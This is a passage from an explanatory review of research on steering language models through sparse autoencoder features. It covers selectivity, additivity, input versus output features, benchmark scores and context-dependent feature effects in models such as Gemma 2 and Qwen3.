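| | Top-K | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| | Sparse shift | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A domain such as science has seven unrelated values, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that steering moved each of them, on average, about half as much as it moved science. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 did not consistently improve or worsen the scores, so correlated training data can't be the main cause.

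Features might also interfere with one another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features in the same run and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta(\text{A and B}) \approx \Delta(\text{A})+\Delta(\text{B})$$

The match was almost perfect for the two values they tested, science and positive sentiment, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Additivity means only that one feature doesn't alter the effect of the other, so effects can be additive without being selective. Suppose feature A raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while feature B raises them by 0.5 and 2. If steering both features raises science by 2.5 and positive sentiment by 3, the effects are exactly additive, even though each feature moves both concepts.

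Additivity is still useful because it makes side effects predictable. In the example, steering A at full strength and B at minus half strength would raise science by 1.75 and leave sentiment unchanged. This works only if effects are also proportional to steering strength, which additivity between features doesn't guarantee. Small interactions can also remain even when R² is near 1. If the changes have a standard deviation of 2, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28.

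The study used two small models, artificial sentences and four concepts with discrete values, so it did not test continuous factors such as degrees of politeness. It also measured effects with a classifier rather than from generated text. The classifier was trained on ordinary activations, so its readings may be less reliable when a feature is at five times its usual maximum. Even so, the study provides a clear example of high disentanglement failing to predict selective control.

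### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Mueller and colleagues chose their features by what activated them, but features chosen this way may be the wrong ones to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which influence what the model writes. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains in rank and probability.

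They scored 100 features from each layer of two versions of Gemma 2. Early layers mostly had features with high input scores, late layers had features with high output scores, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. One early-layer feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A late-layer feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

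In a VAE, the encoder and decoder train together, so a unit that detects colour usually controls it too. A sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct one layer's activations. The language model's later layers are already trained by then, and when a unit detects a concept, they may use that information for something other than writing about the concept.

Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two- to threefold if one removes features with low output scores. That figure compares their results with those published by AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Compared with their own run without the filter, the gain was smaller:

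| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter improved the score by 86 per cent in one layer and 21 per cent in the other. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filter identifies features that steer well, but it doesn't help a user whose concept has no such feature. Prompting the model was still much more effective.

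Later work supports the distinction but chooses features differently. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* found only a weak relation between how interpretable an autoencoder is and how well it steers, with a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. Choosing features by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities improved steering by 53 per cent over choosing them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the features chosen this way, the relation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

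*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set to steer. Other features often steered about as well when their directions were similar to that of a classifier trained to detect the behaviour. This fits the finding that a concept is usually spread over several features, so steering only the top one leaves the others unchanged.

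### One feature in many settings

A feature that controls a model's output may have different effects at different steering strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was active on statements such as "as an AI". When asked about its identity, the model made such statements in 87.5 per cent of answers without steering and in none at the highest strength. At intermediate strengths, it often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering a similar feature replaced the statements with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. The researchers then screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent switch in style, because any steering strong enough to change the style also damaged the text.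 The study suggests that particular feature labels may be wrong, but it doesn't estimate how many are.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that suppressing any one of three features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together filled the text with placeholders. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

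This result may be compatible with the additive effects that Mueller and colleagues found, because log-odds can add up smoothly while the text changes abruptly. Suppose that a placeholder has log-odds of −6, which is a probability of 0.2 per cent, and that suppressing each of three features adds 2. Suppressing one feature raises the probability to only 1.8 per cent, whereas suppressing all three raises it to 50 per cent. It is unknown whether this explains the Qwen result, and the two studies used different models and features.

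The effect of a feature can also depend on the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. For a context with feature activations *z*, they computed

$$\Delta_j = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

where *D* rebuilds the layer's activations, $z_j e_j$ is the contribution of feature *j*, and φ runs the rest of the model. Both terms use the rebuilt activations, so reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. If a feature always did the same thing, all the changes would point in one direction.

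That was rare in all three types of autoencoder Hoang and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B. Features connected with facts, such as the country a city belongs to, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features connected with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, mostly had scattered effects. They conclude that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without giving users a stable direction for steering.

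A feature's name can be accurate even if removing the feature lowers the scores of different words in different texts. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy should lower the score of whichever word comes next in the copied passage. To test the name "copying", a researcher would have to predict that word for each text and check whether its score falls after removing the feature.
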